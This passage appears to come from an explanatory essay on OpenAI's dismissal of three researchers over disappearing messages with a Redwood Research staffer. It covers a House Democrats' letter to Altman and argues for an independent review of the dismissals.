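There may be more to OpenAI's case than it has published. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Disappearing messages make it harder for an employer to check what staff have shared, so OpenAI had grounds for suspicion. But the setting does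 not show what the messages contained, and the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside. People also use such tools to prevent leaks, as Sutskever did when he sent his memo about Altman by disappearing email.

The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them, and wanted answers by 13 November. Members of Congress can press for an explanation, but they can't reinstate anyone, and they had already taken a side by calling the three "apparent whistleblowers". An independent reviewer with access to the messages and the company's policies could assess the dismissals impartially, which neither OpenAI's internal investigators nor the lawmakers can do. This would also cost OpenAI far less than the review of Altman's removal did, since only three people's conduct is in question.
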